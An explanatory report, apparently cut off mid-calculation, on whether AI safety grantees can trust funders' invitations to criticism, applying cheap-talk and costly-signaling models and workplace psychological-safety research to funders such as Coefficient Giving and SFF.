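# When AI safety grantmakers invite criticism: which signals of tolerance are credible

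## Who funds AI safety work and how funders invite criticism

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Outside the AI companies and governments, much of this work runs on philanthropic grants, and a handful of funders supply most of the money. Some of these funders have publicly invited criticism from their grantees. Grantees have a reason to hold back, because the same funders decide whether they can pay salaries next year. How much they should hold back depends on how a funder would treat a critic when the next grant comes up, which grantees cannot observe.

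In this report, a funder is tolerant if criticizing it does not make its grant decisions worse for the critic. Retaliation is when someone gives a critic a worse funding decision, reference or introduction because of the criticism rather than the merits of the work. A chilling effect is when people keep quiet because they expect retaliation, and it does harm even if nobody would have retaliated.

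### From donor to grantee

A donor's money usually reaches a grantee through a grantmaker, an organization that investigates possible grants and recommends or makes them. The grantee is a research group, a policy institute or sometimes one person. In AI safety the biggest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that the organization has given away across all its causes. Other donors matter more than they used to. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger counted over $200 million from them in 2025, out of a total of over $1 billion, which leaves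 roughly four-fifths from Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving's staff describe three routes to a grant in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*: someone sends in a proposal (which the investigator often reshapes), a past grantee comes up for renewal, or Coefficient helps to create an organization it thinks should exist. One staff member investigates the grant and argues for funding it. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides that investigator. This process is fast enough that Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, but it also means that two people's opinion of an applicant can settle most cases. The donor stays out of the daily work but decides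 which fields get money, as Good Ventures did when it withdrew from some areas in 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began as a vehicle for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's philanthropy, puts more people between donor and applicant. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve outside evaluators in three tracks recommended grants to Tallinn that year. Three of them chose to stay anonymous, so an applicant may not know whom to avoid offending.

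The funding chains also overlap, so a grantee who looks for a second funder can easily find one backed by the first funder's money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant platform Manifund last updated on November 1, lists Moskovitz as a second donor to SFF's 2026 main round, with $29 million of the $63 million recommended. He is also among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new grant process modelled on SFF's. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that has started to make grants, holds a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient.

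### How large Coefficient is

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, by Oehlsen's figures. It was on track in September for over $1 billion in 2026, and August alone accounted for $352 million, about as much as the whole of the year before. Manifund's estimates for the eight largest funders look like this:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Can a newcomer apply? |
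|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Yes, to open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No open call at present |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | By email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No |

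(The 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Oehlsen's because Manifund adds up two of its funds, which cover a somewhat different set of grants.)

Five smaller funders in the bulletin expect to give a combined $53 million or so. On these numbers, Coefficient accounts for a little over half of the 2026 total, down from roughly 70 percent in 2025. The actual drop may be smaller, because Coefficient's share will be larger if either the OpenAI Foundation or Longview gives less than expected. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

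### What a grantee stands to lose

Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is an example of dependence on one funder. It received about $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Oehlsen wrote in September 2026 that her colleagues had recommended more than $70 million for the next two years. Berger told Smith that infrastructure of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support."

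Such a lab would find it hard to get its funding elsewhere. Six of the funders in the bulletin take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026. Redwood would need a quarter of that every year, while competing with everyone else in the field. The funders with more money mostly choose their own grantees. A researcher who needs $100,000 is in a better position because several funders make grants of that size, but one who lives from one small grant to the next has little to fall back on if a renewal fails.

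The field is also small enough for reputations to spread. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. They refer applicants to one another; BlueDot, for example, offers to introduce its seed grantees to Coefficient and Longview. A critic who annoys one grantmaker therefore has to wonder whether it will hurt their chances with others.

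Retaliation would also be hard to recognize. Oehlsen expects Coefficient "to keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones," which is reasonable for a funder with more good options than staff time. As a result, neither a critic whose proposal is rejected nor an outside observer can tell whether the criticism affected the decision.

### What Open Philanthropy published in 2018

Open Philanthropy itself described the problem early. *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, a post by Michael Levine dated March 30, 2018, set out the internal guidance that the organization was giving its program officers, the staff who find and investigate grants. The post is still on Coefficient's website, under an editor's note that some of the content may be outdated, so it is safer to read it as a record of what the organization wanted in 2018 than as current policy.

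The post opens with the difficulty of getting honest feedback from potential grantees, who often fear losing funding if they criticize. "By default, we do not get much pushback," Levine wrote, and he worried that the organization was making mistakes that other people could see but did not want to mention. Under the guidance, program officers should build trusting relationships with leaders in their fields, volunteer criticisms of their own work, and ask questions such as "What do you think other people might not like about our work?" Another question has the grantee imagine complaining about Open Philanthropy around the water cooler. The wording is clever because a grantee can answer the first question by reporting other people's complaints without endorsing them, and a third question presupposes that there is something to criticize, which makes "nothing" the awkward answer.

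Two more items address the fear directly. The organization periodically sent grantees a survey that allowed or required anonymity, similar to the Grantee Perception Report that many foundations use. Program officers were also to seek out people who tend to be critical, including those "too powerful to care what we think." Seeking out such people is a sensible way to collect criticism, but it is also a concession, because they have the least to lose. A grantee who depends on the funder can't learn from their frankness how she would be treated if she were frank.

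In the guidance's most ambitious line, Levine wrote that critics should "feel rewarded rather than punished for speaking up," even where Open Philanthropy disagreed with them, and that staff should try to make some tangible change in response when they could. But the guidance has no rule about funding decisions. It does not cover how an investigator should handle a renewal request from someone who has just complained, or provide for anyone else to check the decision.

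The rest of the post is about other problems, but it may contain the best evidence of how strong the pressure on grantees is. Levine wrote that when a program officer mentions that some activity might be good, grantees occasionally come back with a major proposal to do it, even when they have good reasons to think it is a bad idea. People who rewrite their plans around an offhand remark are unlikely to volunteer that the funder's strategy is wrong. Levine also told staff to withhold, in many cases, how interested they were in a grant, so as not to raise false hopes. This is considerate, but it means that a grantee often does not know her chances before she criticizes the funder, so she cannot tell whether they got worse afterward.

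### What other funders have said

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years a main source of small grants to individuals and new projects in AI safety, went further than asking for feedback. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) announced that the LTFF and its parent, EA Funds, would separate from Open Philanthropy, which then employed the LTFF's chair and had paid for EA Funds' entire operations budget over the previous year. One stated aim was to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Another was to make EA Funds itself feel less beholden to Open Philanthropy. According to calebp, some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in their decisions than either he or the Open Philanthropy staff member evaluating EA Funds thought necessary.

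In a comment under the same announcement, JJ Hepburn wrote that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to shut down his organization, AI Safety Support, and that he "might find the courage to say more about this publicly at some point." He received an apology for the bad experience and an invitation to send feedback by private message. Hepburn was already closing his organization and still thought it would take courage to give the details, though one comment cannot show how common such reluctance was.

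The LTFF, a second source of money, gave $5 to 6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund. EA Funds closed it in August 2026, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is smaller.

SFF gives its evaluators some freedom to disagree with its donors. According to its application text, as the listing site Granted AI reproduces it, the donors' priorities guide the evaluators, but the evaluators may support work outside them and sometimes will. The company that runs SFF's process has also criticized itself in public, which is one of the habits Levine recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote in September 2026 that the year's main round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. But SFF also limits speech. The company says it does not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion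 of AI, and in October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant because the recipient had made public statements that SFF found contrary to its values. The withdrawal shows that a funder in this field will pull a grant over what a grantee says in public, though it is not an example of retaliation, since nothing in Manifund's account suggests that the statements criticized SFF.

Coefficient's more recent statements are more about humility toward grantees than about criticism. In his letter, Berger warns against the "strategic funder" who thinks he has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser has said that grantees may disagree with the organization.

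### Four things a grantee might criticize

"Criticism" covers several different acts, and a funder can welcome one while punishing another.

A grantee might dispute the funder's premises about AI risk, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how soon very powerful systems will arrive. Coefficient has some record of tolerating this kind of disagreement among its own staff. Berger wrote that he at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and he later became chief executive. But he was an employee in another part of the organization, and he has since moved toward their view. For outsiders, the risk starts earlier, when the funder chooses grantees, and a funder could produce conformity this way without punishing anyone. A reader who commented on the 2018 guidance on Open Philanthropy's site argued that this happens in animal advocacy, where groups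 close to effective altruism, the movement that shaped the funder's outlook, tend to get money while others do not.

Complaints about grant decisions, including slow answers and bad process, are the easiest for a funder to welcome because they help it do its job without challenging its goals. When another reader proposed cash prizes for grantees who changed Open Philanthropy's mind, the funder replied that it was often looking for "smaller feedback on how our processes are impacting grantees," though it also welcomed criticism of strategy.

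Inviting criticism of a funder's work does not necessarily invite criticism of people, such as a program officer's judgment or conduct, or a donor's politics or business. Levine's sample questions all ask about "our work," and the guidance never mentions Moskovitz or Tuna. Even a program officer who sincerely welcomes criticism of the last funding round cannot promise that the donor will welcome personal criticism.

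AI safety funding also increasingly comes from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which a safety researcher may well conclude are behaving recklessly. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock. Smith called Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for donations after Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned stock-market listings. Berger responded that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the structural concern that the next tier of money would come from equity in the same companies whose systems the grantees examine.

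Funders have begun to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures will donate any equity they get from investing in AI companies to a malaria charity. This policy covers only their own investments, not any shares a future donor from Anthropic might own. Astralis, by contrast, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

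A grantee who sees a program officer respond well to a complaint about paperwork doesn't necessarily learn how the funder would respond to more serious criticism. Suppose she works at a lab with one main funder, and she wants to say that the funder's whole picture of AI risk is mistaken, or that its donors are too close to a company she distrusts. She has read that critics should feel rewarded. What can she infer from that about her next renewal?

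## Why an invitation to criticize is weak evidence by itself

A grantee can infer only a little from a funder's invitation to criticize it, because a funder that punishes critics has nearly as much reason to publish the same invitation. Writing that critics should feel rewarded is easy and doesn't oblige anyone to renew her grant, and she can't check afterward whether the funder meant it.

### Cheap talk

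Economists call statements like an invitation to criticize "cheap talk." *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the term as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs." Such messages can still inform the listener, depending on what the speaker wants her to believe.

Farrell and Rabin explain this with an employer, Rayco, that has to put a new hire, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high. If she would enjoy the demanding job with high ability but be miserable in it without, she will tell Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor how well she does it. Sally then wants that job whatever her ability, so she will always claim high ability, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

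A message is called self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. "We welcome criticism" mostly fails this test. A tolerant funder wants grantees to believe it because it wants the feedback, but an intolerant funder also gains if they do. Good researchers will be more willing to apply, outsiders will think better of the organization, and someone may report a practical problem such as a broken application form. In his blog post *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that bosses usually have superiors to impress. A boss who openly demands agreement looks incompetent, so he does better to appear to seek independent opinions while quietly suppressing dissent. A grantmaker likewise has donors to impress, and even a donor has a reputation to protect.

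A message carries no information about a funder's tolerance if tolerant and intolerant funders are equally likely to send it. The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable an act is from a tolerant funder than from an intolerant one) is then 1. By Bayes' rule, the grantee multiplies her prior odds by this ratio, so her belief doesn't change.

Real funders probably fall somewhere between Sally's two situations. Inviting criticism does have a downside for an intolerant funder, because some people will accept the invitation and the funder will then have to read unwanted criticism. Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when the interests of speaker and listener only partly overlap, the speaker reports only a broad range that contains the truth, even if he knows it exactly.

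A small version of their model shows why. Suppose that funders' openness to criticism is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each funder wants grantees to think it is 0.1 more open than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between what the grantee believes and what that side wants her to believe, which for the grantee is the truth. No funder can credibly announce its exact score, because grantees would subtract the exaggeration they expect, and funders would exaggerate more to make up for it. But funders can credibly send one of two coarse messages, with those below 0.3 admitting that they don't want criticism and those above 0.3 saying that they do. A grantee who hears "no" estimates the funder's openness at 0.15, and one who hears "yes" estimates it at 0.65. A funder at exactly 0.3 wants her to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it has no reason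 to prefer either message.

In this example, 70 percent of funders say yes, so a grantee who hears yes learns only that the funder's openness is between 0.3 and 1. If funders want to exaggerate their openness more, the candid group at the bottom of the scale shrinks. Once they want to look 0.25 more open than they are, no candid group remains and every funder says yes.

### What speaking up costs a grantee

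A tolerant funder by definition does not retaliate, so the grantee only has to worry about the other kind. She should speak if

benefit > P(intolerant) × P(retaliation if intolerant) × loss

A grantee who criticizes her funder risks her grant and whatever she might lose with other grantmakers who hear about it. Her gains from speaking include the value she puts on the funder correcting a mistake, but much of the value of good criticism goes to the funder and to other grantees, while she carries the whole risk. She may therefore reasonably keep quiet when the field would be better off if she spoke.

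The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A grantee thinks there is a 0.70 chance that her funder is tolerant. She believes that a tolerant funder would invite criticism with probability 0.95 and an intolerant one with probability 0.85. When she reads an invitation, she should update to

P(tolerant | invitation) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) ≈ 0.72

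Suppose she has a $300,000 grant at stake and an intolerant funder would retaliate half the time. Before she reads the invitation, her expected loss from speaking up is 0.30 × 0.5 × $300,000, or $45,000. The table compares this with her expected loss after she sees an invitation and after she looks for one and finds none.

| What the grantee knows | Chance that the funder is tolerant | Expected loss from speaking up |
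|---|---|---|
| Only her prior | 0.70 | $45,000 |
| The funder invited criticism | 0.72 | $41,600 |
| The funder did not invite criticism | 0.44 | $84,400 |

The invitation lowers her expected loss by about $3,400, which is unlikely to change her decision unless she was already close to speaking. She would learn much more if the funder didn't invite criticism. Almost all tolerant funders do in this example, so the lack of an invitation would triple her odds that the funder is intolerant. This gives both tolerant and intolerant funders a decent reason to publish one.

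The likelihood ratio of the invitation is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. She would need evidence with a ratio of about 2.4 to halve her expected loss, and a ratio of 6 to bring the loss down to $10,000. She would learn almost nothing more from further invitations, because a funder that is willing to write one is willing to write ten. She needs to see an act that intolerant funders would lose a lot by copying.

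The result depends heavily on the 0.85. If intolerant funders invited criticism only half the time, an invitation would meaningfully reduce her expected loss, to about $27,600. There is some reason to think the true figure is high, at least among employers. HR Dive (2025) reported that Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist at the Wharton School, told a conference that most employers solicit suggestions and concerns but that workers doubt the offers are authentic. If most employers ask, a worker can't learn much from being asked.

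### What an invitation can still do

Invitations can still be useful. A funder that makes decisions on bad information wastes money on things it cares about, and grantees often have the information it lacks. On some subjects, such as paperwork, the two sides' interests match so well that cheap talk works, as it does for Sally in the first case. When an invitation is general, a careful grantee will assume that it covers paperwork and be unsure about the rest. Funders could make their invitations more believable by naming the subjects they want to hear about.

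A private, specific question also has advantages over a public invitation. It takes up a staff member's time, and the grantee can start with a small criticism and see what happens before risking a larger one. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2025) offers some experimental support for private conversation in general. It reports a randomized trial in a global healthcare company, where researchers encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and varied their focus. Meetings about employees' psychological needs made employees feel safer, while meetings about getting tasks done helped only where safety was already moderate. The trial did not test whether managers can get honest criticism of themselves by asking for it in private.

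An invitation might also change how the funder behaves. If Coefficient's staff have said publicly that they reward critics, being caught punishing one would embarrass them more. In the example above, suppose the risk of embarrassment lowers the chance of retaliation by an intolerant funder from 0.5 to 0.4. The grantee's expected loss then falls from $41,600 to about $33,300, more than twice the drop from updating her beliefs. But the earlier statement has no such effect if nobody can tell retaliation from an ordinary rejection.

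Farrell and Rabin call a statement about what the speaker will do self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. An intolerant funder's promise that "We won't hold it against you" fails this test, because the funder will still want to punish the critic once the criticism arrives. Economists disagree, however, about how strictly to apply such tests. In a hunting game that Farrell and Rabin discuss, each player does best if both hunt a stag together, but each also prefers that the other hunt stag even if he hunts rabbits himself. Robert Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag is worthless in this game, since a player would make it whatever he intended. Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but still suspected that talking would help a good deal. They also remark that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than they should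 according to game theory. A grantee who ignored every invitation would also be making a mistake, though a smaller one than a grantee who took them all at face value.

### Conformity without retaliation

A funder can sincerely want the truth, never hold a grudge, and still hear mostly agreement. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this happens when a supervisor has to judge work subjectively.

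Hanson explains the model with a boss who wants to know some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can work to estimate it well, and the boss has a rougher estimate of his own. The boss wants to reward careful work, but he never learns the true answer, so the best he can do is check how close the employee's estimate is to his. This gives the employee a reason to find out what the boss thinks and move her answer toward it. The boss loses information because of a scheme he set up to get more of it, even if he isn't vain or vindictive. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to avoid incentive pay in such cases, since employees who gain nothing by agreeing have less reason to adjust their reports to match the boss's view.

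AI safety grantmaking fits this model closely. Nobody can yet check whether a research agenda made a catastrophe less likely, so a grantmaker has to judge a grantee partly by whether her reasoning seems sound, and reasoning tends to seem sounder when it supports a conclusion the grantmaker already holds. Suppose a grantee tells her program officer that the funder's view of AI timelines is badly wrong. He isn't offended, but he thinks she has made an error, so he trusts her judgment slightly less when her grant comes up for renewal, and he sincerely believes he is judging her on the merits.

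This may or may not count as retaliation, but it costs her money in the same way. If it lowers her chance of a $300,000 renewal by five percentage points, speaking up has another $15,000 in expected cost, even if she is certain that the funder bears no grudges. An invitation to criticize doesn't reduce this cost, because she already believed the funder was sincere.

An experiment by the management researcher Ethan Burris suggests that listeners rate people lower for disagreeing. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals played managers and read comments from an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs, and were less likely to accept their ideas. The role-play was small, and the participants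 knew the employee only from written material. But unlike a program officer whose own strategy is under attack, they had no history with the employee and nothing at stake.

Hanson thinks Prendergast's model is incomplete because it implies that a boss should hide his opinion until the employee has done her work, yet the bosses of real yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Funders vary in how much they reveal. Levine's guidance had staff hide their interest in many grants, whereas a grantmaker that publishes its priorities and invites proposals to match them gives applicants much of what they need to agree with it. Publishing priorities is still reasonable, because the grantmaker would otherwise get many proposals it could never fund.

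### Experiments on asking for criticism

Workplace researchers have tested something close to the grantee's problem. They measure psychological safety, people's belief that risky behavior such as speaking up won't lead to personal harm. The usual advice to managers who want more of it is to ask for feedback. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2022) compared asking for feedback with having leaders tell their teams about criticism they have already received.

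The main test was a field experiment in several companies, which Grant describes in strategy+business' *Building a culture of learning at work*. The researchers randomly assigned some managers to ask their teams for constructive criticism, and others to describe a time when criticism had helped them and say what they were now trying to improve. Teams whose managers asked for criticism reported more psychological safety over the following week, but the gain did not last. Teams whose managers disclosed past criticism gained less in the first week but still reported more safety a year later. Grant gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they are better evidence of which approach lasts than of how much either achieves.

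Coutifaris and Grant interviewed leaders and employees two years later to find out why. Beasley's *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* reports that most of the leaders who had asked for feedback either became defensive when they got it or ignored it. Some found it useless, or felt unable to act on it, and stopped asking. The leaders who had disclosed criticism had in effect promised their teams to keep doing so, and employees responded with feedback that the leaders could use. At first, though, some employees suspected that their managers were fishing for compliments or picking out comments that made them look good.

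Because the researchers chose at random which managers would ask for criticism, those who asked were no more tolerant to begin with, on average, than those who didn't. The experiment therefore shows that getting a leader to ask for criticism does not reliably make him good at taking it. It can't show whether leaders who ask of their own accord are already more tolerant, which is what a grantee wants to know about a funder. In another study in the same paper, Coutifaris and Grant looked at CEOs who had been given no instructions. They found that asking for feedback and sharing it each independently predicted board members' ratings of the top management team's psychological safety. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a voluntary invitation is some evidence of tolerance, as it is in the worked example.

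Grant ran a further test at a large grantmaker, the Gates Foundation, whose leaders worried that staff were playing safe in their annual strategy reviews. Melinda Gates read harsh comments from staff surveys aloud on camera and responded to them. The researchers randomly assigned employees to watch this video, to watch her talk in general terms about the culture she wanted, or to watch neither. The group that saw her respond to criticism had the strongest "growth mindsets," meaning that they were most inclined to recognize their own shortcomings and work on them. The general talk, which resembles a web page that welcomes criticism, had less effect. But the test included only employees, not grantees, and it measured their attitudes toward their own faults. Grant says that employees were also less afraid to criticize their leaders afterward, but he doesn't compare the three groups on this.

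### Do people speak up when the boss is open?

In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a chain of casual restaurants about their general manager's behavior and whether they spoke up with ideas for improvement. They also followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Managers' openness predicted speaking up more consistently than did transformational leadership, a more inspirational style. Openness seemed to work largely by making people feel safe.

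The effects were modest. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a detailed summary of the paper, leadership explained an additional 6 percent of the variation in speaking up among the restaurant crews. Among the shift managers, it explained 2 percent after the researchers controlled for how much each person had spoken up before, or 8 percent without that control. The crew survey relied entirely on employees' own reports. An employee who was happy at work might have rated both her manager and herself favorably, although the researchers controlled for job satisfaction.

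Detert and Burris measured how open employees found their manager's behavior, which they distinguished from "espoused openness," such as an open-door policy. A funder's website shows a grantee only espoused openness. If even a manager's behavior explains only a few percent of the variation in who speaks up, we should not expect a stated policy to explain much.

The effects may be larger in grantmaking, though. Detert and Burris thought their estimates might be near the low end because restaurant workers can easily take their skills to "the store down the street." People with specialized skills and few alternative employers have more to fear from an angry boss, so the boss's openness should matter more to them. A lab like Redwood is in a similar position because it would struggle to replace its main funder, so it has more reason to look for solid evidence of openness before relying on it.

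People who need approval may be especially hard to reassure. HR Law Canada's *Leadership transparency alone doesn't guarantee employees will speak up in the workplace* (2024) describes two studies in Belgium that surveyed 484 leaders and almost 3,000 of their employees, with a month between measurements. Open communication by a leader made some employees feel safe, but those whose self-worth depended on other people's approval did not feel safe and did not open up. The parallel with grantees is loose, because their dependence is financial and not a matter of insecurity. But an open manner plausibly does the least to reassure the people who most need the other person to like them.

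A more basic limitation of the studies is that employees see their boss every week. In Coutifaris and Grant's experiment, teams learned within weeks whether a manager who had asked for criticism could cope with it. A grantee may deal with her program officer a few times a year and find out only at the end of the grant whether it will be renewed. She also rarely sees how the funder treated other critics, whereas a restaurant crew would notice if a colleague lost her good shifts after complaining. So a grantee can believe a false invitation, or distrust a sincere one, for much longer than an employee could.

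A funder can also retaliate without firing anyone, by declining to make the next grant, which it was never obliged to make. And the restaurant workers were offering ideas for improvement, which is closer to complaining about slow grant decisions than to arguing that the funder has misunderstood AI risk. On the whole, these differences make it riskier to trust an invitation from a funder than one from a manager.

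### Signs of caution in the field

There is little direct evidence on whether people in AI safety discount these invitations, and what exists comes mostly from the Effective Altruism Forum, where many grantees and grantmakers post. A 2023 post there asked readers what they thought was wrong with Open Philanthropy. The poster had noticed that the forum contained few specific criticisms of the organization, even though Moskovitz described the forum as working like an appeals board for Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest. The poster's own criticism was that technical AI safety money went mainly to organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that close ties to Open Philanthropy staff seemed almost necessary to get it.

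Some replies disputed the post's substance. One commenter pointed out that its list of well-funded organizations covered only those in the Bay Area, which a reader could easily miss, and posted the public grant figures. Another thought the causation ran differently, with people who care about AI safety moving to Berkeley because everyone else is there, then going to the same parties as the grantmakers and sometimes dating them. The thread is weak evidence of a chilling effect, because we would expect few public complaints if people were afraid, but also if they were fairly content or had complained in private.

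The *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* provides stronger evidence. The research group CEARCH interviewed experts about who funds the effective altruism movement's own infrastructure, such as career advice and fundraising organizations. Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and SFF together supplied 82 percent of this money, so the field was even more concentrated than AI safety funding is now. CEARCH anonymized by default every expert who criticized a large grantmaker, to protect them from backlash. It also said that criticizing EA Funds went against its own interests, since it might need money from EA Funds later.

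CEARCH made anonymity the default for the experts and gave backlash as the reason. Its staff knew these funders well and could presumably have read any invitations the funders had published, yet they still thought that critics needed protection. We can't tell from this how many of the experts would have insisted on anonymity, and researchers often grant it as a routine courtesy. Fear of losing money made CEARCH careful, but it still published its criticisms under its own name.

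The anonymity made some of the criticism hard to verify. An EA Funds employee replied at length that the parts of the report about EA Funds were "mostly incorrect or substantively misleading," and that CEARCH had attributed views to its leadership based on notes from one informal call. One disputed claim was that a major donor had found EA Funds' leaders frustrating and had stopped coordinating with other funders. The employee doubted this because EA Funds kept track of all the major donors and could not think who it might be. CEARCH stood by its notes and said that the person was wealthy and advised several other grantmakers. Readers could not settle the matter without the person's name. A funder that hears criticism only from anonymous sources will be unable to check some of it, and may dismiss complaints that are true.

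The same employee thanked CEARCH for making technical criticisms rather than "paradigmatic" ones, saying that people feel compelled to answer technical points, while broader attacks just make them feel bad or smug. This preference is sensible and probably common among people who have to answer criticism, but it also suggests that funders will be less receptive to a grantee who objects to their whole outlook than to one who objects to their response times.

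One of CEARCH's interviewees did come forward in the discussion and publicly criticized the career advice organization 80,000 Hours in detail. The interviewee had been one of its largest donors from 2014 to 2018 but had since stopped giving to it, and so was not risking a grant from anyone by speaking out.

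## What makes a signal of tolerance credible, tested on prizes for criticism

Some acts are evidence that a funder tolerates criticism because an intolerant funder would lose too much by copying them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when signals of this kind exist. The paper is about employers, who can't see which applicants are able and may still not know soon after hiring them (Spence 1981, *Signaling, Screening, and Information*). Grantees likewise can't see which funders tolerate criticism, and may still not know soon after accepting a grant.

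### Spence's condition

In the simplest version of the model, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but able workers find it easier, so an amount y of education costs them y/2 and costs the others y. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. If the requirement is 1.5, meeting it costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5, so only able workers meet it and employers can tell the two apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has this effect. If employers required only 0.5, everyone would meet the requirement, and if they required 3, nobody would, so in both cases employers would learn nothing.

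For a funder, let B be what it gains when grantees believe that it is tolerant, such as franker feedback and better applicants. An act separates the two types of funder if

cost to a tolerant funder < B < cost to an intolerant funder

An act can be very expensive and still fail this test. Suppose B is $2 million, and a funder considers offering $225,000 for the best criticism of its work. Both tolerant and intolerant funders would gain by offering the prize, so it doesn't distinguish them. At $5 million, neither would offer it. No other amount would separate them either, because the same prize costs both types the same. Now suppose the funder must also publish the winning criticism of its strategy. A tolerant funder minds this as much as losing another $100,000, and an intolerant one as much as losing $3 million. The combined loss is then equivalent to $325,000 for the tolerant funder and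 over $3.2 million for the intolerant one. Since B is $2 million, only the tolerant funder goes ahead.

This example assumes that a reputation for tolerance is worth the same to both types. It is probably worth more to a tolerant funder, which will use the feedback it gets. If B were $3 million for the tolerant type and $1 million for the other, only the tolerant type would gain from offering a $2 million prize, even if the money were its only cost. A huge prize is therefore some evidence of how much a funder wants to hear arguments. But the prizes funders have paid are small next to their budgets. Open Philanthropy's $225,000 contest in 2023 cost about 0.13 percent of what it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding the following year.

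Supporting a critic is harder for an intolerant funder than for a tolerant one, and when the funder is this rich, the difference is mostly not about money. Criticism is more embarrassing if the funder's staff take it as an insult. The funder also loses control, because a critic with two more years of salary can keep criticizing, and the funder can't choose her next target. A grantmaker may have trouble with its donor, who could ask why his money supports someone who says he is wasting it. If the donor is touchy, tolerant grantmakers face this trouble too, and they may avoid supporting critics even though they hold no grudge.

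Funders vary in how much criticism they tolerate, so even a good signal only makes it more likely that a funder is tolerant. A signal doesn't have to be intentional. If a funder renews a critic's grant purely because the work is good, the renewal is just as informative as a deliberate signal, as long as intolerant funders would rarely do the same.

### Three routes to credibility

A costly signal makes a grantee more confident that her funder is tolerant, because an intolerant funder would probably not have sent it.

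A commitment makes an intolerant funder less likely to retaliate, because it removes the option or penalizes it. For example, a funder could let an outsider recheck every renewal that it denies to a recent critic. In the running example, a commitment that cut the chance of such retaliation from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the grantee's expected loss from $45,000 to $9,000, even if her opinion of the funder stayed the same. The commitment only works if someone enforces it.

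She can also rely on the funder's track record with critics, even if no single episode is very informative. If she knows of three critics whom the funder treated decently, and each episode was twice as likely with a tolerant funder as with an intolerant one, the combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But she can multiply the ratios only if the episodes are independent. If a funder keeps funding one mild critic and mentions him often, she has only one observation. A funder can also be patient with small complaints for years and still react badly to the first serious one. And a track record can't form unless some critics speak up without knowing how the funder will react.

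### Renewing a harsh critic's grant

Suppose that a harsh critic of the funder has a grant up for renewal. A tolerant funder renews it with probability 0.40, since funders turn down many renewals for ordinary reasons. An intolerant one renews it with probability 0.05, perhaps because the work is too useful to lose. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones. The likelihood ratio of a renewal is 0.40/0.05, or 8, and a grantee who sees one should update to

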